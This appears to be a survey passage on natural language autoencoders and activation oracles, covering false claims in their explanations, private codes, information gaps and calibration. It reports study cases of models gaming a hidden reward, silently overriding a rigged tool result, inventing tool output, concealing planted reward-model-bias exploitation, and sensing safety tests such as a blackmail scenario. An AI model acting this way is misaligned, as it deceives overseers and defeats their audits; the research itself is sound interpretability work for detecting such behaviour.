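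The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the explanations. The explainer needs reinforcement learning because it draws its words at random, as Hendricks and colleagues' generator did. For the open-weight models, the explainer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more probable.

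An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given this task, because it has never received an activation from a later layer where it expects a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The explainer learned to write these lists from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the lists. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

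The warm-start lists are one model's guesses about what another model is processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases. The lists also keep the explanations readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some explanations became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) kept rising. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start wording helps prevent this. To check whether the two networks shared a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

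### Evidence from combined and edited activations

One way to check that an explanation depends on the activation vector is to give the explainer a vector that no input text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) built such vectors from word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four open-weight models, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. For analogies where the explainer never mentioned the fourth word when given the activation for the third word alone, the figure was still 77% to 82%.

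They also subtracted a model's activations from those of its Taboo copies, which conceal a secret word. For most copies, the explanations of the difference named that word.

These results show that the vector influences the text, but they do not show that the target model uses what the text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the rhyming couplet, where the explanation at the end of the first line was about a verse ending in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They added the difference to the target's activation at the line break:

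Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

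The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely regardless of what the original activation was doing. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activation of a single token in the system prompt. This increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the model's original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

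In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each feature found by a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's result.

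The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, though the graph does not test that interpretation.

Explanations can also suggest where to look for other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

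### Correct themes and invented details

The explanations in these cases also contained plainly false details. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text the target had read. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. About 64% of the Opus 4.6 explainer's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims that gave other details. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source on the subject that the passage did not mention.

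Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for repeated themes and treating individual facts with suspicion. They found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points. They also examined the explainers that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models, and found 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted. These models are smaller than Opus 4.6, and Lek and colleagues used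 a different judge and different criteria, which may account for some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results. A correct claim about what the model was planning could also count as unsupported, because the source text would not mention the plan.

The same explanations were still informative. When Lek and colleagues gave a separate language model an explanation from one of the released explainers and ten possible continuations of the source passage, the model chose the right continuation at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore contain enough information to identify a passage even when most of its claims are unsupported.

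### Why false text can rebuild an activation

Suppose a target model has only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about lakes and (0, 1) for texts about forests. The explainer writes "desert" for the first and "city" for the second. The reconstructor learns to turn "desert" into (1, 0) and "city" into (0, 1), so the error is 0 and the FVE is 1, although both explanations are false. Because the explainer and reconstructor learn together, any consistent difference between the explanations is enough to rebuild the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits explanations claim by claim and, for this reason, also scores them with an independent reconstructor.

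Real explanations are less arbitrary, but false details can work in a similar way. One passage used by Lek and colleagues gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it offered three different names, including Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Those surnames are wrong but end like the right one, and a reconstructor could learn to use that similarity.

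The post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* (2026) measures how much such details matter. Its author trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that the source text did not support about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations. They then rewrote 400 explanations and passed them through the reconstructor. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072, so the reconstruction depended more on the specifics, which were usually false, than on the topics and style.

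Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped the reconstructor might help identify false claims. They deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to test any single claim reliably. They are also consistent with the findings about names and numbers, since a false claim can help reconstruction less than a true one and still help a good deal.

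### An explainer that starts from false summaries

If false text can carry the necessary information, an explainer that learns to write falsehoods from the beginning should also be able to reach a high FVE. A replication in the summer of 2026, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's released code but changed the warm-start summaries. One explainer learned from Claude's best guesses about what the model was processing. The other learned from summaries Claude deliberately made implausible.

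After the warm start, a reconstructor that read Claude's own summaries reached an FVE of only 0.33 with the implausible ones, compared with 0.61 with the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the difference. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim in the explanations of 1,000 new texts was plausible.

| Summaries used for the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
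|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two explainers rebuilt activations almost equally well, so a user who saw only the FVE could not tell which one to trust, even though one made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. Training made the first explainer's claims less plausible and the second's only slightly more plausible.

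In other experiments, the same researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the explainer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same in every explanation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so it only takes up space. Training therefore pushes the explainer to drop uninformative text, but this pressure doesn't apply to false statements that vary with the activation, because they are informative.

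The researchers propose two reasons for the implausible explainer's high FVE. First, a few true fragments may be enough for the reconstructor to score well. Claude usually quoted the passage's last words correctly even when it made up everything else, and an explainer trained only on the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary with the source in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn. For example, Claude might tend to invent one kind of falsehood for passages about exercise programmes and another for recipes. Both reasons could apply, and the experiments do not establish how much each contributes.

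The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic used 100,000 to train on the same model. Even the explainer with the ordinary start made plausible claims far less often than the one for Opus 4.6, so larger models may produce better explanations. The comparison also confirms that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy, since the Opus 4.6 explainer was much more accurate despite its lower FVE of 0.61.

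### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The false claims so far are about the text the target read, so anyone can check them. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would have a more basic limitation even if every such claim were true. They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does. In their example, an explanation might say that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all the reconstructor needs to locate the activation. If so, deleting the statement about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false one would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

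Šekrst and Geld give another example from research on how Claude Haiku 3.5 finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represents Texas, then answers "Austin". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model identified it. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score the two phrases equally. They acknowledge that this example is idealised, because a real activation contains more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical vectors.

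The example of classifiers A and B needs no such simplification. For the grebe on the lake, both have the hidden values (1, 1). The text "a waterbird's beak, with water behind it" is enough to rebuild those values exactly for either classifier. The further claim "and the beak decided the label" is correct for A and wrong for B, but adding it can't improve either reconstruction, because both are already exact.

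Denamganaï describes similar evidence from a system that Slava Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic's. Its explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the explainer and reconstructor worked together, not that the explanations were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the explainer did.

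In their editing experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by replacing "rewarded" with "penalised". Šekrst and Geld reply that this does not answer the objection, because the edited word identifies a different region of activation space and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. The model's response shows that this region affects the output, but not whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, since each could respond to the same change in the same way.

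The distinction matters most when researchers cannot check an explanation by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without saying so. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of 50 explanations indicated that the model thought it was in a test. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work were positive. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards those it has when a prompt says it is being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic.

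Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would also differ between the two, so the results do not establish that the model believed it was in a test. They also criticise the publicity. The title of Anthropic's announcement describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and they worry that regulators and other readers will take the output as testimony about what a model thinks.

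Their argument shows that a good reconstruction gives no support to claims about what a state does, but not that those claims are usually false. The attribution graph in the arithmetic case supported one of them. Šekrst and Geld still regard NLAs as useful for generating hypotheses, and suggest how to test them more routinely. A researcher would edit the statement about what the state does and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the score gives the statement no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference between the two vectors and compare the result with what the statement predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest publishing the identifying and explanatory parts separately, reporting the rate of false claims, and requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences.

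### Changing what training rewards

The simplest fix is to reward accuracy directly. In the post about Qwen3.6-27B, the explainer was also rewarded for the share of names, numbers and similar details in its explanation that appear in the source text. After 800 further training steps, that share had risen from 12% to 42%, while the FVE had barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419, so the explainer did not need the false details to reach that level of reconstruction. But the score counts only exact matches, so an explainer can raise it by copying names from the source without saying anything true about how the model used them.

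Lek and colleagues instead change what the reconstructor has to do. They point out that true information in an explanation may not improve a single best guess. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without an explanation, any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down but leaves right and left equally likely. A guess pointing right then has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2 and the explainer gets no reward for the information.

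In Lek and colleagues' system, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps, because it excludes up. The explainer's reward depends on how much its text helps at many levels of noise. Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues note that the new reward does not require them to be true.

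Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and designed tests closer to what a person auditing a model would want to know. The first group covered facts about a text's author that the model might use for prediction but could not report well when asked, such as the author's native language or the period in which a book was written. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself. This comparison is stricter than many earlier ones because the same model did worse even with the full text. The information could still be inferred from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text.

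A second test checked whether the NLA's explanations could identify the reason for a decision. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. They then removed the misleading square and asked again. They concluded that the square had caused the error if Qwen now answered correctly, and that it had not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer both times. Another language model had to determine whether the square had caused the error from the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square. Unlike a reconstruction score, this test can show whether an explanation gives the correct cause.

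In the third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. They checked whether the explanations indicated that the result was false, for instance by mentioning "mock license records". The test's results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs.

Bazzani and Mossing then gave their explainer activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, they also rewarded claims that a language model judged to match the source text or its likely continuations, and penalised false ones. The improved NLA did better than the original on most of the tests and made considerably fewer false claims, although the accuracy reward made it less sensitive to concepts they had added to the activations. The researchers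 also trained a separate version to explain averages over as many as 256 tokens, which would reduce the computation needed to examine long transcripts. Averaging works for information spread over a long passage but dilutes anything present at only one token.

The accuracy reward had to be brief, because when Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the explainer avoided errors by becoming vague. In one example, the source text was an announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell. The ordinary explainer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the constant reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

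Scores on every test rose in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explainer replaced this information with details that were more useful for rebuilding the vector. Performance on the misleading square did not improve after the first 100 steps or with any of the changes. They think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, and cite an earlier finding that NLAs and several similar methods were no better at predicting this than a reader with only the transcript.

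### Examples that the target model can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, remove the reconstructor altogether. Their system receives a direction in the target model's activations and writes example texts that should produce activations in that direction. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. To score a text x, they run it through the unchanged target model and compare the activation at each token with the direction v:

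s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over all tokens t

Here hₜ(x) is the target's activation at token t, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The target is not trained with the MAEM, so the two cannot develop a shared code the way an explainer and a reconstructor can. Anyone with access to the target can check an example by running the target on it once.

For instance, the researchers gave the target model a sentence about someone pushing a cart with a bad wheel past "aisle six". The sentence never mentions a shop, but from the activation at its final full stop, the MAEM wrote a new sentence about a person letting a cart drift through a grocery store.

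De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their MAEM on Qwen3.6-27B and compared it with an NLA. One test used directions they had built from texts about known concepts. A language model read eight outputs from each system and chose the concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's examples and 92.8% with the NLA's explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the real passages that most strongly activated the direction, taken from 10 million tokens of web text, it was right 61.4% of the time.

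The NLA was better than the MAEM at naming things that the prompt left unstated and the target had to work out. For 81.5% of factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, at least one of eight NLA explanations contained the relevant word, compared with 50.0% for the MAEM. A description can directly name a concept that an example may express without using the word.

An example text also contains no claims about the target model that could be false. But the reader has to work out what the examples have in common and may get it wrong, as MILAN can when it names a unit from the images that activate it most. The MAEM's examples are also less varied than passages from real text. When a language model used them to describe features found by a sparse autoencoder, its descriptions covered 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages.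 About 11% of features did not respond to the best of eight examples, and 6.5% did not respond to any of 64. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also warn that the system could learn to write meaningless text that scores well.

Running an example through the target shows that the example produces a particular kind of activation, but not that this activation determined the original output. The same is true of TEXTER's generated pictures.

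## Information that is missing from the activations read, or present and not reported

An explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out the reason for the decision. Suppose a classifier labels a grebe "waterbird" because of the lake in the photo, and the explainer mentions only the long neck and pointed bill. The activations the explainer read may have contained nothing about the lake, or the explainer may have left it out. Readers can't tell which happened from the explanation alone, but the remedies differ. Researchers need a better explainer if the information was in those activations. Otherwise they have to read activations from elsewhere in the classifier, because no explainer can recover information that is missing from its input.

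In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) calls missing information a storage gap and unreported information a readout gap. Dingeto looks for both in NLAs.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto audited the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, which reads layer 20. The audit changes one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative, leaves the rest alone, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It scores reconstructions as

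r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and floor is the average cosine similarity between rebuilt activations and activations they do not belong to. A score of 0 is therefore chance level, and 1 is perfect. The effect of a claim c in an explanation z is

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c flipped)

The claim counts as grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a claim is grounded if flipping it lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.75, but not if the score falls only to 0.80. "Grounded" means only that the reconstructor depends on the claim. The claim may still be false, and the target model may never have used what it describes.

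The edits need checking, because an edit that also rewrites the surrounding text does extra damage. One language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, and its errors inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, so they carried a good deal of information about the activations. But only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

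These figures are lower bounds because the reconstruction score often fails to detect information that the activation contains. In a control test on a topic that was certain to be in the activation, the score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the corrected share would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Much of the missing detail seems to be absent from the activations themselves. Probes on the same activations recovered the general subject of a text about three times as accurately as its specific facts (roughly 18% against 6%, after correcting for chance). Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score mostly reflects the gist. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, while masking the content words left 4%. The masking test is weaker evidence for this conclusion because it removes names and numbers along with the subject.

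The conclusion also seems to conflict with the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, in which replacing names, numbers and quotations harmed reconstruction more than rewriting the topics did. Both results could be right, because that experiment replaced all the details at once, and many details that hardly matter individually may matter a lot together.

Denamganaï also found that single claims make little difference when a released NLA's reconstructor is used to compare how well two texts match an activation. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original above a fluent copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a sample of just 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also assumes the explainer's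 original text is true, which is doubtful when so many of an NLA's claims are false.

### Stories whose contents are known exactly

Nobody can list everything that a real model's activation contains, so Dingeto trained small target models on artificial stories built from a template. Each story names a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The explainer reads an activation taken between the object and the activity, so it cannot learn the activity or the ending from that activation. A second template, about a customer at a marketplace, works the same way.

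The explainers confidently stated all five details, including the two that had not come up yet. In the marketplace stories, probes could recover some of the earlier details 55% to 72% of the time, but the explainers stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time, compared with 5% to 10% for guessing. This is a readout gap, because the activations contained much more information about those details than the explainers reported correctly.

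### Private codes

Some of the false details in these stories helped the reconstructor. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explainer placed her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Flipping "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and flipping "mirror" by 0.11, while flipping the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

Dingeto uses the term "private code" for false wording that carries information between an explainer and a reconstructor that were trained together. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. One code in the marketplace stories used a detail that came later in the story than the point where the explainer read the activation, so the wording could not have described anything in that activation.

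To test whether the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this explainer's output. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

Tests on larger models have found little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only small losses when they paraphrased or translated explanations. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning. The rebuilt vector moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording or word order. They would probably miss a code like Mia's, because a faithful paraphrase of "at the market" still places her at a market.

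The Qwen2.5-7B explainer in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* began from deliberately implausible summaries. An independent reconstructor would also help show whether it had developed a code or was relying on a few true fragments. Dingeto's artificial stories have small vocabularies and fixed sentences, which may make codes easier to form.

### Training the target model to keep information readable

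Dingeto first tried rewarding the explainer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement, because the explainer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions made matters worse, because it removed details that probes could previously read.

The method that worked, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen information easy to decode. It attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one layer, and trains them together with the model:

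L = L_LM + w · L_heads

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_heads is the heads' loss for predicting the chosen information, such as the place in a story, and w is its weight. To lower the total loss, the model has to keep that information in a form a linear predictor can read. Dingeto then measures success with new probes, since the heads and the model could have adapted to each other.

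In the artificial stories, the new probes recovered all of the chosen details. This came with an increase of 0.001 nats in L_LM, or a fall of about 0.1% in the model's typical probability for the correct next token. Explanations from new explainers trained on these models included the correct chosen details almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep track of whether each had occurred recently. Given two random passages, one with the word and one without, new probes scored the passage with the word higher 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. The model's next-token loss increased by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the typical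 next-token probability by 13% to 18%.

A new explainer stated the recent words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% on the ordinary model. But a probe that reported the same share of the words present was correct in about 80% of its reports. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not close this gap. Private wording also persisted, since many of the explainer's grounded words were still false. Dingeto recommends checking the explainer's claims with probes, which still caught most false claims when an adversary had chosen the claims to keep the reconstruction score high.

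RECAP has to continue for as long as the target model trains. When Dingeto removed the heads and trained the model further, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the heads' loss every tenth step preserved much of it. The benefit is also limited to the chosen words, so researchers have to know in advance what they will want to read.

For a bird classifier, the heads might predict whether the background contains water. The activations would then contain information about the water partly because the researchers had trained them to, which is the kind of influence Barratt avoided by stopping the gradient. Finding that information would not show why the classifier chose a label. In Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activations that held the chosen information changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003.

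### The effect of the layer and the token

Information can also be missing from one layer and present in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Some of its training texts discussed an invented Oxford study of 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

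Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the general motive, so a user who read only that layer would have learned what the model favoured but not why.

The information seems to be missing from the activations read, because earlier research had also found a feature for reward-model bias near the model's midpoint and none in later layers. That evidence is not conclusive, because it came from sparse autoencoders, which can also miss concepts. The explainer also began as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its own weights may have contained information about the study.

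The best depth for reading activations varies by model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested oracles on copies of four models that hide a secret word. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% from those three-quarters of the way through. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle could read the word mainly from activations between a quarter and half of the way through. These scores measure the oracles' answers, so a low score could mean either that the word was missing from the activations or that it was present and the oracle didn't report it.

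The choice of token also matters. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated an explanation for each of the about 4.7 million tokens in their transcripts. When a model was hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", the word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions, so someone who read only one position would usually miss it. But explaining every position may not be necessary. On three of their four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions, chosen only from the structure of the conversation, preserved about 96% of the success rate.

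An explanation can miss information even when the activations come from a token near where the model expresses it. In one safety test, where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of the activations at the tokens right next to those words did not mention the suspicion. The model must have represented the suspicion somewhere to write it, but the result does not show whether those activations lacked it or the explainer left it out.

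### Oracles that learn not to name a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* provides a more controlled example of oracles not reporting information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some copies gave hints about their word, while others refused to discuss it. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from these copies, thinking an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy might become especially good at reading it.

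The opposite happened. The table shows how often oracles named the hidden word when reading the copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the word game. The second column also counts close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf".

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
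| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for the copies that refused, which were harder for every oracle. The blind spot depended on the oracle's training, not on the model it was reading. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

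The information seems to have reached the oracle. When the target models were giving hints, a linear probe on the oracle's own late activations identified the hidden word about 93% of the time (chance was 20%). But the oracle's output layer, applied to the same activations, ranked the word very low. For the "leaf" copy, the typical rank of "leaf" in the vocabulary was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model, 68 in the "moon" oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. Removing the effect of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability, so much of the suppression seems to arise in those layers.

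The probe result is weaker evidence than the layer experiment, which made the word itself more probable in the oracle's output. Each copy of the model may have a recognisable signature in its activations, so a probe could learn to tell the copies apart without detecting anything about leaves or moons. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for their probes on the target models, and it also applies to the probes inside the oracles.

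A likely reason for the blind spot is that traces of the hidden word were present throughout the oracle's training but never helped it answer a training question. The oracle could have learned to ignore them, although the experiments do not test this directly. Barratt's explainers could develop a similar blind spot if a classifier's activations always carried a sign that it relied on backgrounds, but that sign never helped the explainer predict a human-written sentence.

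Training on modified models does not always have this effect. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an NLA on the differences between modified models' activations and the original model's, which made its explanations name the secret words of unseen modified models more often.

### Whether an oracle's confidence shows when it is wrong

A reader could guard against omissions and guesses if an oracle's answers came with a measure of confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared five such measures on their four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each combination of oracle and method. They wanted a measure that is higher for right answers than wrong ones and is calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

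Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. On Qwen3.6-27B, its stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right.

Repeating the question works better. The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most common one:

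confidence = answers that match the most common answer / 20

At the standard level of randomness, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 89% of random pairs, depending on the oracle. Confidence and accuracy differed by 6 to 18 percentage points on average. Researchers who know the answers for about five secret words can use them to adjust the randomness and reduce this gap.

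The best method, forced choice, needs a list of possible answers. It computes the probability that the oracle would answer with each of the 20 words and scales these probabilities to add up to 1, in effect turning the oracle into a classifier with 20 labels. Accuracy was 53% to 65%, compared with 22% to 43% for free text, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 92% to 96% of random pairs.

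Forced choice also reveals a readout gap. In nearly all its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. Forced choice among the 20 words found the right one in 32% to 48% of these cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. In free text, generic words had taken up probability that would otherwise have gone to the secret word. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list and would have to rely on agreement between answers or on the probability of a single answer.

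None of these measures protects against a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles often remained confident while giving most of the probability to a wrong word. An oracle that has learned to avoid "leaf" might give the same wrong answer 20 times, and the agreement would make it look reliable.

### Finding where the information was lost

When an explanation leaves out a suspected reason, researchers can look for the cause by probing the activations for the information, intervening to see whether the classifier uses it, and then checking whether the explainer reports it. This order saves work because an omission is a fault in the explainer only if there was something relevant to report. The table applies these steps to the water behind the grebe.

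| Probe finds water | Changing it changes the label's score | Explainer mentions water | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | No | Storage gap |
| No | Not tested | Yes | The explainer guessed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stored but not used |
| Yes | Yes | No | Readout gap |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

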